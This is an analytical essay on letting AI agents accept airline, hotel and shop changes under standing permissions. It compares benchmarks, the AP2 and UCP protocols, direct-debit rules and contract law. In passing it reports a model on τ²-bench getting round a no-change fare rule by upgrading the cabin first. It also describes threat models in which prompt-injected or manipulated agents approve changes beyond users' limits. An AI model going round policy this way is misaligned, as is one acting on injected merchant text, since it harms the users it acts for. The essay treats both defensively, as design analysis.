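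For a permission with numerical limits, a developer could divide the work between the model and a separate program. The model finds the proposal and records its details, such as the new arrival time. The program reads the stored limits, which the model cannot edit, and checks the proposal against them. Only the program can send an acceptance to the airline. A mistaken or manipulated model could still supply a wrong arrival time, but it could not treat 100 minutes as within a 90-minute limit.

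### How well agents keep to rules

The best-known tests of agents following booking rules come from customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent a written policy and tools for changing a database of orders or flight bookings, while a second language model played the customer. After each conversation, software compared the database with the correct final state. The benchmark also measured how often an agent succeeded on every repeated attempt at the same task. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half the tasks, and in the retail tasks it succeeded on all eight attempts less than 25% of the time.

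Models have improved greatly since 2024, so those scores are weak evidence of how well agents on sale in late 2026 perform. Repeated success is still the right measure for a standing permission. If an agent handles each proposal correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 66% chance of handling eight in a row correctly. Over months of messages from airlines, shops and utilities, even a small error rate produces several wrong decisions.

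A successor from 2025, *τ²-bench*, added telephone support in which the customer also has to act, for example by changing a setting on the phone. One of its airline tasks exposed a weakness in judging rules one step at a time. The airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, and the agent was supposed to refuse a request for one. Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 that the model instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights. This counted as a failure on the benchmark, but Anthropic considered the solution legitimate.

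The same sequence could hurt a user whose agent applies a standing permission. An airline might first move the traveller to a fare with weaker protections and then propose a change that the new fare allows. An agent that compares each change only with the latest booking could approve both, but code that also compares the result with the original booking would detect the lost protection.

In both benchmarks, the agent acts for the institution and keeps to the airline's policy while a customer asks for exceptions. A test of standing permissions would instead have the agent act for the traveller while a simulated airline proposes changes. Some changes would fall just inside the traveller's limits, some just outside, and some would have an important loss hidden in cheerful wording. The test would score wrongful acceptances and needless referrals separately, because an agent can avoid every wrongful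 acceptance by always asking the traveller.

The tests of Conleash and of Yan's tool classifier come closer, because in both, a program enforced rules that users had set. The errors in Yan's test came from the model that sorted the tools. This suggests that developers who move the comparison into code should work hardest on extraction.

### Limits that code cannot check

Code can test whether a hotel room is "equivalent" only by comparing measurable features, which can miss what the guest cares about. For example, two rooms may have the same floor area, bed and price, while one is above a nightclub.

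In a combined design, code first checks the change against every limit that involves a number, a date or a fixed list. If the change passes, the model checks it against the vaguer limits and either lets the acceptance proceed or refers the change to the user. The model cannot approve a change that the code has rejected. A hotel's message could still lead the model to accept a room above a nightclub as equivalent, but the code would reject a higher price or the loss of free cancellation.

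Janus, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, also starts with fixed rules, but it passes any calls those rules do not approve to an assistant that can consult the user. This can spare the user some questions, because the assistant may recognise a harmless request that the rules do not cover. Under a standing permission, letting the assistant approve these calls alone would be risky, because they include changes that have just broken a limit. The developer could let the assistant explain the failure and draft the question, but leave the decision to the user.

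The stricter arrangement leads to more referrals. A cautious model may ask about every room whose description differs by a word, and the user may then start approving by reflex. Users can reduce the number of referrals by marking some vague preferences as unimportant, or by approving particular substitutes in advance. According to Cornelißen, the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's rules also tells models not to store a one-off request as a lasting preference, so a guest who once accepts a room above a nightclub has not agreed to noisy rooms in future.

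If the code and the model both rely on the same inaccurate summary of the hotel's message, one error can pass both checks. The developer can reduce this risk by taking the fields from the hotel's booking system and also showing the model the original message, so that a conflict between the two leads to a referral. If the system has no field for noise and the message doesn't mention the nightclub, neither check will find the problem, and the guest will depend on being able to undo the change.

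## What agent-commerce protocols record and what they leave out

When a traveller's agent accepts a new arrival time, the airline cannot tell whether the traveller's permission covered the change. If the two sides later disagree, the main evidence is a log that the agent's provider keeps. Purchases by agents raise the same problem, and technology and payment companies have written protocols that let a shop or card company check a user's authorisation for itself. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created, covers the authority to buy and pay. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers a purchase from searching a catalogue to tracking the order, and can use AP2 at the checkout.

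### From permission to receipt in AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which covers version 0.2, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a potential attacker. A model may draft a permission and shop under it, but it may not approve the permission for the user or decide whether a purchase complies. In the documentation's sample purchase, the agent may buy one model of trainers from one shop for at most $200. If the user will be away when the agent buys them, the purchase takes six steps:

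1. The agent drafts an open mandate, which sets conditions (called constraints) for a purchase the agent has yet to make.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a phone wallet or a fixed part of the agent's app, shows the user these conditions. No language model may control it. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandate. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so other software cannot use it.
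3. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and fills a cart. The shop signs a checkout that fixes the item, the price and, in this sample, 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for this checkout alone. It contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents.
5. The company that supplies the card details tests the payment against the user's constraints and releases a payment credential. The shop then tests the cart. Both must use conventional code for this.
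6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the mandate it answers. A refusal also produces a receipt.

Each purchase has two linked mandates, a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the payment companies, and both go through these steps. A user who is present can skip the open mandate and approve the finished checkout directly.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss. The evidence is only as reliable as the trusted surface. AP2 lets the agent's provider run that surface and sign mandates with the provider's own key, so a shop must trust the provider to have obtained real consent. An outside issuer can instead vouch for the surface, which would give users better evidence in a dispute with the provider.

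### What the constraints can express

Several AP2 constraints resemble the limits in the flight permission.

| AP2 constraint | What the verifier tests | Closest limit on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The shop is on the user's list | Who may use the permission |
| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the user's list | Who may use the permission |
| Line items | The cart holds acceptable items in the right quantities | A list of named substitutes |
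| Amount range | The payment lies between a minimum and a maximum | A ceiling on the fare |
| Budget | This payment and earlier ones together stay within a total | The total change, but only in money spent |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has uses left | The number of changes |
| Execution date | The payment date falls within a set period | The period in which changes may happen |

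The line-items constraint lists the products a user will accept, including substitutes, and the verifier matches product identifiers against that list. In one example, the user will take red or blue shoes, plus one kind of socks. A cart with red shoes and the socks passes, but a cart fails if it has both pairs of shoes or lacks the socks.

A verifier that does not recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. It can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished checkout, just as a careful agent asks the traveller about a change when a field is blank. A shop can also require the user's confirmation if it is unsure it can meet the request.

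AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandate lasts one hour. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second checkout until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Otherwise a manipulated agent could buy the trainers twice, with each purchase under $200. AP2 does not yet cover agents passing their mandates to other agents, so it does not solve the problem of two helpers who each count only their own changes.

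Version 0.2 still has minor flaws. For example, it defines the amount range in whole cents but gives a sample maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars.

A larger limitation is that every AP2 constraint describes an acceptable purchase, and none compares a changed purchase with the original. A traveller could set a maximum fare of €210 but could not require a new flight to land within 60 minutes of the existing booking's arrival time, because AP2 has no field for the existing booking and no measure of the difference.

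### An order after the purchase

After checkout, the purchase becomes an order. UCP's *Order Capability*, in the version of 25 August 2026, divides an order into three parts. Line items list what the user bought, fulfilment covers delivery promises and shipping events, and adjustments cover everything else, such as refunds, cancellations and exchanges.

When an order changes, the business sends a signed notice to the platform, UCP's term for the company whose agent or app placed the order. The notice contains the whole order in its current state. The platform uses the business's public key to check the signature and the contents. It then confirms that the order was placed with this business, since otherwise a dishonest shop could send validly signed notices about another shop's orders.

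The platform must acknowledge the notice quickly and process it afterwards. The acknowledgement shows only that the notice arrived. The order specification doesn't define a reply for the platform to accept or refuse a change, or a step that checks the change against the user's permission.

Many notices cover events that need no consent, such as a shipment or a completed refund. But the same kind of notice can cover changes that the user might well have refused. Line items can change after the purchase, and the business can split, merge or adjust its delivery promises. An adjustment can record any change after the order, and a positive amount means an additional charge, such as when a customer exchanges an item for a more expensive one. The business chooses the label for each adjustment and may add a description. One sample description is "Customer requested", but the adjustment has no field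 for evidence of a request.

An adjustment can have the status "pending". In the specification's example, this status marks a return that is not yet complete, and no rule requires the business to wait for the user's approval.

A platform could still compare each notice with the user's limits and raise an alarm, although by then the business may have made the change. The line items would help with this comparison, because each keeps its original quantity alongside its current one and stays on the list even if the business removes it. The delivery section gives only the current promise. A platform therefore has to keep earlier notices to detect that a delivery date has slipped three times, but UCP advises platforms to discard order data they no longer need. A business may also overwrite an old adjustment instead of adding a new one. A platform that applies standing permissions would have good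 reason to keep the original order until the permission expires.

AP2 doesn't close the gap, because UCP attaches AP2 mandates only to checkouts. A separate extension for recording a buyer's consent covers carts and checkouts but not orders. UCP's OAuth scope for managing orders governs what a platform may do for the user, such as cancelling an order, but doesn't limit what the business may do.

*About orders* describes how Shopify, which runs online shops for many merchants, implements the April 2026 version of UCP. Shopify notifies an agent whenever it commits a change to an order. The only order tool it gives agents, get_order, reads the order's current state. An agent that objects to a change has to do so outside these tools, for instance by writing to the shop.

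### Bananas by weight

In one of UCP's examples, a customer orders 2.00 lb of bananas at $0.79 per pound, for a total of $1.58. The person picking the order weighs out 1.90 lb. The shop records the actual weight and adds an adjustment of minus 0.10 lb and minus 8 cents. The current quantity now equals the quantity delivered, so the order line counts as fulfilled.

UCP also lets the platform check sums of this kind. In a similar example, three apples weigh 1.14 lb instead of the expected 1.20 lb, and the order contains every number the platform needs to confirm that the shop calculated the 12-cent credit correctly. But the order does not record how far the weight was allowed to differ.

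Such a limit would be easy to apply. Suppose the customer accepts any weight within 10% of the amount ordered. The bananas are 5% under, so they pass. At 2.40 lb they would be 20% over and cost 32 cents more, so the agent should ask the customer. UCP's fields could record either result, but doing so would not trigger a check against the limit.

The missing step hardly matters for the bananas, since users don't want to be asked about 8 cents. It matters more when the same fields record an exchange that adds $80. A closed AP2 payment mandate authorises one specific amount, so a shop should need fresh authority to collect more. The mandate doesn't protect users from changes that involve no payment, such as a delivery delayed from Friday to the following Wednesday.

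### Hotels and restaurant meals

Hotel bookings change in more ways than grocery orders. Hospitality Net's *Hotels in the cart*, an opinion article, points out that guests move dates, add nights and leave early, and that their right to cancel depends on the rate they chose. Some taxes may not be settled until the guest arrives, so even the original price may not be final. The article also argues that a $400 spending limit does not mean the agent has understood the room's terms.

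Southern (2026), in *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking*, reported on 28 September that UCP had published a draft specification for hotel bookings, which Google will adopt in AI Mode, its conversational search, over the coming months. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this first milestone lets an agent check availability, preview a booking and complete it, including the guest's details and the payment schedule. Google's list has no step for approving a later change, but it is only a brief summary, and the draft may cover changes elsewhere.

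AP2 is optional for hotels, and Google mentions it mainly for future bookings by autonomous agents. The hotel's own terms govern the reservation, and the guest must accept them while booking, so the hotel can still make any change those terms allow.

For food, UCP's roadmap lists menus, ways to customise a dish, tipping and delivery notes. It doesn't cover what happens if a restaurant runs out of a dish after taking the order, which is where a standing permission would help most. For shopping, it lists loyalty benefits, personalised recommendations and upselling. The roadmap is not a commitment, but if UCP follows it, businesses will have a standard way to suggest extra purchases before users have a standard way to limit changes to their orders.

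### A mandate for changes

Neither protocol describes a mandate for changes, but AP2 lets developers define new types of mandate and constraint, so they could add one. The design sketched here is an inference from the two protocols' rules, applied to the flight due to arrive at 18:00.

The traveller would first approve an open change mandate on a trusted surface. The mandate would contain the traveller's limits, an expiry date, and a hash of the checkout that the airline signed when it sold the ticket. The hash gives both sides the same baseline.

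To propose an arrival at 18:50, the airline would sign the complete new booking and a deadline for answering, and keep the current booking open until that deadline. UCP would need a new status for a proposed change that has not been answered. The airline would also have to state whether it was asking for agreement or using a right it already had under the contract.

Fixed code on the agent's side would then test the proposal and, if it passed, sign a closed change mandate containing the proposal's hash. After an acceptance, the airline would return a signed receipt with the new booking and the traveller's deadline for undoing the change. The code would use that receipt as the starting point for its next test.

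Each new constraint needs a unique name, a data format and an exact method of evaluation. The 60- and 90-minute limits easily meet these requirements, but "an equivalent room" does not, because AP2 requires conventional code to validate constraints.

This design would give weaker protection than AP2 gives a purchase. When an agent buys trainers, the company that supplies the card details checks the payment independently of the shop. When an airline moves a flight, there may be no payment to check, so the only outside verifier is the airline. The airline wants the change accepted, and it could also learn the traveller's limits by testing them. The check before the agent signs would therefore matter most. AP2 already suggests running such a check in fixed code as one way to protect the agent's key. If the agent signed for a 100-minute change anyway, the signed documents would at least prove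 the breach afterwards.

Expiry would also work differently, because the traveller cannot know when the airline will propose a change. A mandate that lasted an hour would be useless. The shortest workable period might run from the day of booking to the day before departure, so it matters more that the traveller can withdraw the mandate early.

The rule on unknown constraints would make the design safe to introduce gradually. An airline that did not support a 90-minute cap would have to reject the mandate, and the agent would ask the traveller. But travellers would answer about as many questions as before until many airlines supported the new constraints.

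### Where the other standards stand

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, and two FIDO working groups, on agentic authentication and on payments, will continue developing it. Version 0.2 may therefore be revised, and the working groups would be a good place to propose a mandate for changes. Mastercard's related project, Verifiable Intent, is meant to give shops and banks a tamper-resistant record of what a consumer authorised an agent to buy.

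EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo's proposed Intent Services would let companies involved in a card payment register, retrieve and manage what the consumer authorised before, during and after the transaction. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and to signal that one took part in a payment. A record that companies can still consult after the purchase would suit a standing permission better than one that expires at the checkout, but a service for card payments would probably not cover changes that move no money.

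The Legal Context Protocol, a new open standard, records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). A user who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, for example, has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. This matters because retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

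PYMNTS describes the protocol as recording terms before a purchase, so it does not by itself add a step for consenting to later changes. Its record could still serve as a baseline for checking changes that a price limit would miss. If a hotel later offered a cheaper rate without free cancellation, the agent could compare the offer with the terms it had accepted and refer the change to the guest.

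## Notice, caps and refunds in direct debits

No protocol yet offers a mandate for changing a booking, but companies have long held mandates to change a payment. UK direct debits are more than 50 years old, and companies collected 5.03 billion of them in 2025, according to *Bacs Payment System statistics* from Pay.UK, which runs the system. A customer who pays an energy bill this way signs a mandate once, and the company then tells the bank each month how much to take.

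To protect customers when the amount of a direct debit rises, some countries require the company to give notice, some let the customer set a cap or approve the new terms, and some make it easy to get the money back afterwards.

### What the customer signs

The European Payments Council's *Guidelines for the Appearance of Mandates* (2025) show the standard mandate for SEPA Core, the scheme for consumer direct debits in euros. The customer authorises the company to send instructions to the bank, and the bank to debit the account as instructed. The form identifies the customer, the company and the account, and has a box to tick for one-off or recurrent payments. It has no field for an amount, a cap or an expiry date. One specimen mentions a sum, but only in the insurance application above the mandate.

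Unlike the flight permission, this form specifies little beyond who may use the permission. If the company collected 40 euros one month and 4,000 the next, it would probably breach its contract with the customer, but the form gives the bank no amount to check the payment against.

A mandate lapses after long disuse. A company may not collect on a SEPA mandate that has gone unused for 36 months, according to ABN AMRO's *Timelines for SEPA Direct Debit*. UK banks keep an instruction on file for at least 24 months after the last payment, according to Bacs' *FAQs*. Each payment restarts the period, so an insurer that collects one premium a year can keep its mandate valid indefinitely.

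Under the UK's electronic system for setting up direct debits, the company keeps the signed form, and the customer's bank usually doesn't see it. If a customer denies signing, the bank can ask for a copy, and a company that fails to produce one within seven working days may have to repay what it collected. This gives companies a strong reason to keep good records.

US rules require the consumer's own signature or an electronic equivalent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, adds that a merchant cannot authorise payments on the consumer's behalf. It does not mention AI agents, so it is unclear whether a consumer's own agent could sign.

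### Notice before the money moves

Under the UK's *Direct Debit Guarantee*, a company must tell the customer 10 working days before any change to the amount, date or frequency of payments, unless they have agreed on a different notice period. SEPA Core has a similar rule, with a default of two weeks. The company can give notice in an invoice, an email or a text message, and the customer doesn't have to reply.

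In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Its section on recurring payments (eCFR, *Preauthorized transfers*) requires written notice at least 10 days before a payment that differs from the previous one or from the authorised amount. The company may instead let the customer choose to be notified only when a payment falls outside a set range, or only when it differs from the previous payment by more than an agreed sum. The CFPB's commentary requires a range that the customer could anticipate. For a gas bill, it suggests a range from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter bill.

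These two options resemble the flight permission's limits on the total change and on a single change. The range is fixed, but the agreed difference is measured from the previous payment, so a company could raise a bill in small steps without ever having to send a notice. Regulation E's range is also weaker than a limit in a standing permission, because a payment outside the range still goes ahead unless the customer stops it.

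India requires notice before almost every recurring debit, even when the amount has not changed. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) sets the current rules for recurring payments by card, prepaid account and UPI, the country's instant payment system. At least 24 hours before a debit, the company that issued the customer's card or account must send a notice with the merchant's name, the amount, the time and the reason. The merchant therefore has little influence over how the notice describes the payment. The customer can opt out of that debit without cancelling the mandate. Only automatic top-ups for road tolls and a national transport card are exempt.

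An agent could immediately check a notice that arrives a day before a debit, which a person might easily miss. But in India, opting out of the debit requires an additional authentication step, such as a one-time code, while letting it go through requires no action. An agent that notices a wrong debit at night may therefore have to wake its user to refuse it.

### Caps and approvals

European customers have the right to have their bank limit direct debit collections to a certain amount, a certain frequency or both, under *Requirements for credit transfer and direct debit transactions*, an article of the EU's SEPA regulation. The standard mandate has no field for these limits, so a customer who fills in the company's form without also asking the bank sets none.

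Variable recurring payments, a newer UK method, build the limits into the consent. Under the 2020 definition from OBIE, the body that set the UK's open banking standards, the customer approves the consent once, with strong authentication at their own bank. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* lists what the consent contains: the payee, a maximum for each payment, a maximum for each period, and an expiry date, unless the customer leaves the consent open-ended. Under Open Banking's customer experience guidance, the service that sets up the payments can fill in these values beforehand but must let the customer change them. A hurried customer may well accept the suggested values.

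A cap on the total taken in each period resets when the next period starts. With a maximum of 60 pounds per calendar month, a company could take 60 pounds on 31 March and another 60 on 1 April.

In India, both the customer and the regulator set caps. For mandates with varying amounts, the customer must be able to choose the maximum for any one debit. Whatever they choose, a debit above ₹15,000 needs additional authentication. The threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. Customers who never think about a cap still have some protection against a very large debit.

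Under Australia's PayTo, a customer approves a payment agreement through their bank, and the merchant can later ask to amend it. The payments company Volt explains in its developer guide that unilateral amendments take effect without the customer's approval, while bilateral ones require it. Its example of an amendment awaiting approval changes the maximum payment and the end date. Beyond Bank, an Australian bank, tells its customers that any change to the payment terms needs their approval.

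The bank shows the customer the new terms in bold. If the customer doesn't answer before the request expires, the original terms stand. According to Up's *PayTo Product Terms*, the bank records the answer in a central database of agreements. ANZ's developer guide states that an agreement can have only one bilateral amendment pending at a time.

This is close to the change mandate that AP2 and UCP lack. The customer's own bank asks them to approve each proposed change, and if they don't answer, the agreement stays as it was. Only one amendment can be pending at a time, so a merchant cannot get two approved that each assume the same starting terms.

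### Refunds in place of consent

Under the UK Guarantee, a customer is entitled to a full and immediate refund from the bank if the company or the bank makes an error. The bank then reclaims the money from the company. Access PaySuite's *direct debit indemnity claims* lists the reasons a bank can give for reclaiming it, including a lack of advance notice and an amount that differs from what the customer was told.

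The refund doesn't settle whether the customer owed the money. A customer whose phone company takes the wrong amount can reclaim it, but still has to pay for the calls. *Issues with a Direct Debit*, a page of customer guidance on the scheme's website, also explains that a bank may ask for more information before accepting there was an error.

*DRN 5930661* is a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms. A customer, Miss P, told Co-op Bank that a company had given her no notice of a payment, and the bank refunded her immediately. The company then challenged the claim with a statement, addressed to her, which said it would take the payment on or just after 17 February. The ombudsman considered this valid notice.

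Under SEPA Core, a customer can get a debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason, even if there was no error. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)* describes this right as "no-questions-asked". For a debit the customer never authorised, the period is 13 months. A separate SEPA scheme for businesses gives no right to a refund of an authorised payment, so a business that objects has to ask its bank by the due date to block the payment. The current consumer rulebook will apply until the next edition takes effect, which the European Payments Council's *SDD Core Scheme Rulebook Public Consultation Document on 2026 Change Requests* (2026) schedules for November 2027.

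The SEPA refund largely replaces prior consent. A company can collect an amount that the customer never approved, but the customer can claim it back within eight weeks. The customer therefore doesn't have to check each bill in advance, and the company can still pursue a debt that is due after a refund. This works because a refund reverses a debit almost exactly. The customer loses only the use of the money for a few weeks and perhaps an overdraft fee.

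Other schemes rely less on refunds. Regulation E lets US customers stop a recurring payment beforehand and report an incorrect or unauthorised transfer, which the bank must investigate, but it gives them no general right to reverse a correct payment. The payments company Paytia points out that variable recurring payments have no equivalent of a card chargeback, so customers depend more on setting sensible caps.

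### One bill under six schemes

Suppose a monthly bill rises from 40 to 55 units of the local currency, as the contract allows. In schemes that ask the customer to set a maximum, the customer has chosen 50. The US customer has chosen to be notified only of payments below 30 or above 60. The European customer has not asked the bank for a limit.

| Scheme | Who tells the customer | Who must agree | How the customer can stop or reverse it |
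|---|---|---|---|
| UK Direct Debit | The company, normally 10 working days ahead | Nobody | Cancel beforehand, or claim a refund if there was an error |
| SEPA Core | The company, normally two weeks ahead | Nobody | Claim a refund within eight weeks, without a reason |
| US Regulation E | Nobody, because 55 is within the range | Nobody | Stop the payment beforehand, or report an error |
| UK variable recurring payments | The company, if it wants a higher cap | The customer | Keep the cap at 50 |
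| Australia's PayTo | The customer's bank, when the company asks for a higher maximum | The customer | Decline the request or ignore it |
| India's e-mandates | The card or account issuer, at least 24 hours before any debit | The customer, who must authenticate to raise the maximum | Keep the maximum at 50, or opt out of the debit |

The European customer can reverse the increase most easily, even though nobody had to ask for their agreement. The US customer may not hear of it until the money has left their account. But that customer chose to receive fewer notices, and a bill of 55 may be normal in winter.

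If the customers with a maximum had set it at 60, all three of their schemes would have allowed the payment without fresh approval, although the Indian customer would still have received a notice. With a maximum of 50, the customer still owes the 55 after the bank refuses the debit, so an energy customer with a low maximum could face a late fee every January.

### Refund claims and their misuse

Juniper Research surveyed 2,002 consumers for Pay.UK's *Market perceptions of Direct Debit* (2026), and 408 of them, about one in five, had made a claim under the Guarantee. This is the best available figure for how often people use the UK refund. Of those who had claimed, 90% described the process as positive.

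The true share is probably lower. In the survey, 61% wrongly thought that direct debits involved payment cards. When asked what the Guarantee does, people aged 18 to 29 gave a refund for a problem with a product or service as their second most common answer. So some of the 408 may have been remembering a card chargeback or an ordinary return. The survey didn't limit claims to a particular period, so its figure can't be turned into a yearly rate.

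In the same survey, 16% of merchants reported difficulty with refund claims under the Guarantee, about as many as reported late payments. But 80% said the Guarantee made them more likely to offer direct debit. Pay.UK has an interest in favourable results, but this one is plausible because customers are more willing to sign up when they know they can get their money back. An airline might accept a generous right to undo changes for the same reason.

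The evidence that payers misuse refunds comes mainly from the companies that lose money from it. In a 2017 interview with the trade publication Motor Finance, Adrian Dally of the Finance & Leasing Association, which represents lenders, gave the example of a customer who has paid for a car in instalments and, in month 35 of 36, tells the bank they never authorised the payments. The bank would refund the customer at once, and the lender would have to prove the claim false. Dally said the association's members had seen banks pay refunds without checking whether the claims were valid, but that the process worked without problems in the vast majority of cases.

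A rule change in February 2017 gave companies 14 days to challenge a claim. Lenders also wanted a time limit of between four and 13 months on claims, because they don't keep customer records forever. There was still no time limit as of October 2025, according to the payments company GoCardless. A company that deletes an old mandate to comply with data protection law can therefore lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

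### Payday lenders and repeated attempts

Payday lenders caused a different kind of harm, because the customer usually did owe the money. When an account was empty, some lenders tried to debit it repeatedly, or split one payment into several smaller requests. A failed attempt cost the lender little, but the borrower's bank could charge a fee each time. In a 2016 study of online payday loans, the CFPB found that half of borrowers had been charged these bank fees, which averaged $185 per affected borrower.

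In the UK, lenders mostly used continuous payment authorities, which let a company charge a debit card repeatedly and are not covered by the Direct Debit Guarantee. From July 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, made payday lenders stop after two failed attempts and barred them from using these arrangements to take part payments. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a similar rule in 2017, requiring lenders to get a new authorisation from the borrower before trying again after two consecutive failures. The rule's payment provisions did not take effect until March 2025, when the bureau said it would not prioritise enforcing them.

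Regulation E also requires a bank to keep blocking a payment that a customer has stopped, even if the company submits it again. It bars lenders from making automatic repayment a condition of most loans, although the CFPB's commentary allows them to offer a lower interest rate to borrowers who choose it.

The regulators had to limit the number of payment attempts. A cap on each payment would not have prevented this harm, since every request could be within the cap, and notice would have helped only borrowers who could find the money in time.

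### What carries over to bookings

The flight permission counts changes the agent accepts, but not proposals the traveller turns down. An airline could therefore propose a 19:40 arrival every evening until the traveller gives in. To prevent this, the agent could borrow from the two-attempt rule and automatically decline a change the traveller has refused twice, until the airline offers something different or the traveller reopens the question.

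An agent could follow Regulation E's gas-bill example to help people who can't think of a suitable limit. It could look at how much a flight's schedule usually moves in a season and suggest a range based on that. The agent should suggest the range rather than the airline, because the airline would gain from a wide one.

The ban on compulsory automatic repayment would also work well for bookings. Under a similar rule, an airline could offer a discount to travellers who grant a standing permission, but it would still have to sell tickets to those who don't.

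The UK rule that a company must produce the mandate or risk repaying the money could also be applied to bookings. If a traveller disputed a change, the airline would have to show the permission and its notice or owe the traveller a remedy. The traveller's provider would keep its own log, but the traveller wouldn't need it to start a claim. A time limit on claims would be sensible, so that neither side has to store records for years.

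PayTo's treatment of silence is harder to copy. When a PayTo customer doesn't respond to a proposed change, the merchant can keep collecting under the old terms. An airline that has cancelled the 18:00 arrival cannot keep it available while waiting for the traveller to respond. The rule works for changes that the institution wants to make, such as a new fare type, but not for those that events have forced on it.

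Bookings also have no equivalent of the customer's bank, which can refuse a debit above the cap and pay a refund before the company agrees. If a traveller paid an airline by card, the card issuer may be able to recover the fare, but it can't put the traveller back on the old flight.

That is also why refunds cannot replace consent for most travel. Someone who discovers an unwanted debit after seven weeks can still recover all of it. But if an agent accepts a later arrival and the traveller misses the last ferry to a wedding, the traveller can at best recover the cost of the ticket.

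How much an agent may accept without asking should therefore depend on how completely the user could reverse the change. A higher subscription fee with a refund right like SEPA's needs little checking in advance, so the agent could accept it and report it. A hotel's offer of a different room needs somewhat more checking, because the guest can switch back while the original room is still free. If an airline moves a flight that the user needs for a connection, the agent should ask first unless the new time clearly leaves long enough to connect.

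## Acceptance by silence in contract terms and travel bookings

An Australian customer who ignores a proposed PayTo amendment keeps the old terms. Many consumer contracts instead have a clause that lets the company treat silence as acceptance of new terms. This resembles a standing permission because the customer consents once and the company makes changes later. But the company writes the clause, which often has no expiry date and no limit on what may change.

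### How the clause works

Postbank, a German bank, used a typical acceptance-by-silence clause. It offered customers each change in writing at least two months before it would take effect, and treated anyone who had not objected by then as having agreed. The bank had to point this out in the offer. For changes to payment services or regular fees, it also had to tell customers that they could leave immediately and free of charge.

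Other companies treat continued use as acceptance. When Bank of America added a term to its credit card agreements in 1992, it told customers that the term would apply to all past and future transactions if they kept using their accounts. A change made this way is harder to refuse than one made under Postbank's clause, because a customer has to stop using the account to avoid agreeing.

The flight permission has ten fields, but Postbank's clause covers only who may make changes, which contracts they affect and how much notice the customer gets. It doesn't restrict which terms may change, by how much or how often. Courts in Europe and North America have had to decide whether customers can really have agreed to a clause this broad.

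### Badie and Douglas

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the California Court of Appeal considered a term the bank had introduced in 1992. The term let either side insist that an arbitrator or a court-appointed referee decide a dispute, instead of a judge and jury. The bank had notified customers through half-page inserts enclosed with their monthly statements. The card agreement already let the bank change "any term, condition, service or feature" if it gave notice, and the bank argued that giving notice was all the agreement required.

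The court disagreed, mainly because the original agreement covered fees, interest, payments and similar matters but not how to resolve disputes. Customers who let the bank change the "terms" had agreed to changes in subjects the agreement already covered, and they had no reason to expect a new kind of term.

The court also relied on the duty of good faith. A company with the power to change a contract may not use it to recover an opportunity it gave up when it made the contract. If the power had no limits, the customer could argue that the bank had promised nothing. Customers also did not give up their right to a jury by continuing to use their cards, because a waiver had to be clear and unambiguous. The court thought the bank had designed the insert to play down the change.

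The decision directly protected only the four customers who sued. Their lawyer thought it should apply to 12.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rules B of A Clause Unenforceable* (1998).

An agent could read a standing permission in the same way. If a traveller lets an airline change "the booking" but lists only times and seats, the airline should not be able to use the permission to add an arbitration clause or shorten the period for claiming a refund. A list of the attributes that may change is more reliable than a general phrase that a court later interprets by what it thinks the traveller expected.

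In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that new contract terms did not bind a customer who had not been notified of them. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, and Talk America then took over the business. It added service charges, an arbitration clause, a ban on class actions and a clause choosing New York law. According to Douglas, the company posted the new contract on its website without telling him, and he kept using the service for four years.

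The court reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer, and that nobody can accept an offer without knowing about it. Customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. Even if continuing to use a service can count as agreement, it does so only after proper notice. Douglas said he had no reason to visit the website because the company charged his credit card automatically. His standing permission to collect payment had therefore made it easier for him to miss a change to the rest of the contract.

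The law firm Fenwick (2007) pointed out that neither court had seen the original contract, so nobody knew whether Douglas had agreed that a notice on the website would be enough. If he had, the result might have been different. *Douglas* is therefore strong authority against changes without notice, but weaker against a clause in which the customer agrees to poor notice.

### The European rules

The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 applies to standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it creates a significant imbalance against them contrary to good faith. An annex gives an indicative list of terms that may be unfair, including, in point 1(j), terms that let a company alter the contract unilaterally without a valid reason specified in the contract. A second part of the annex makes allowances for some contracts, such as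 open-ended ones that the consumer is free to leave after reasonable notice.

The directive on payment services expressly mentions agreement by silence. A bank may agree with its customers that they accept a change unless they object before it takes effect. The bank must propose the change at least two months ahead, explain that silence counts as acceptance, and let customers who object leave free of charge.

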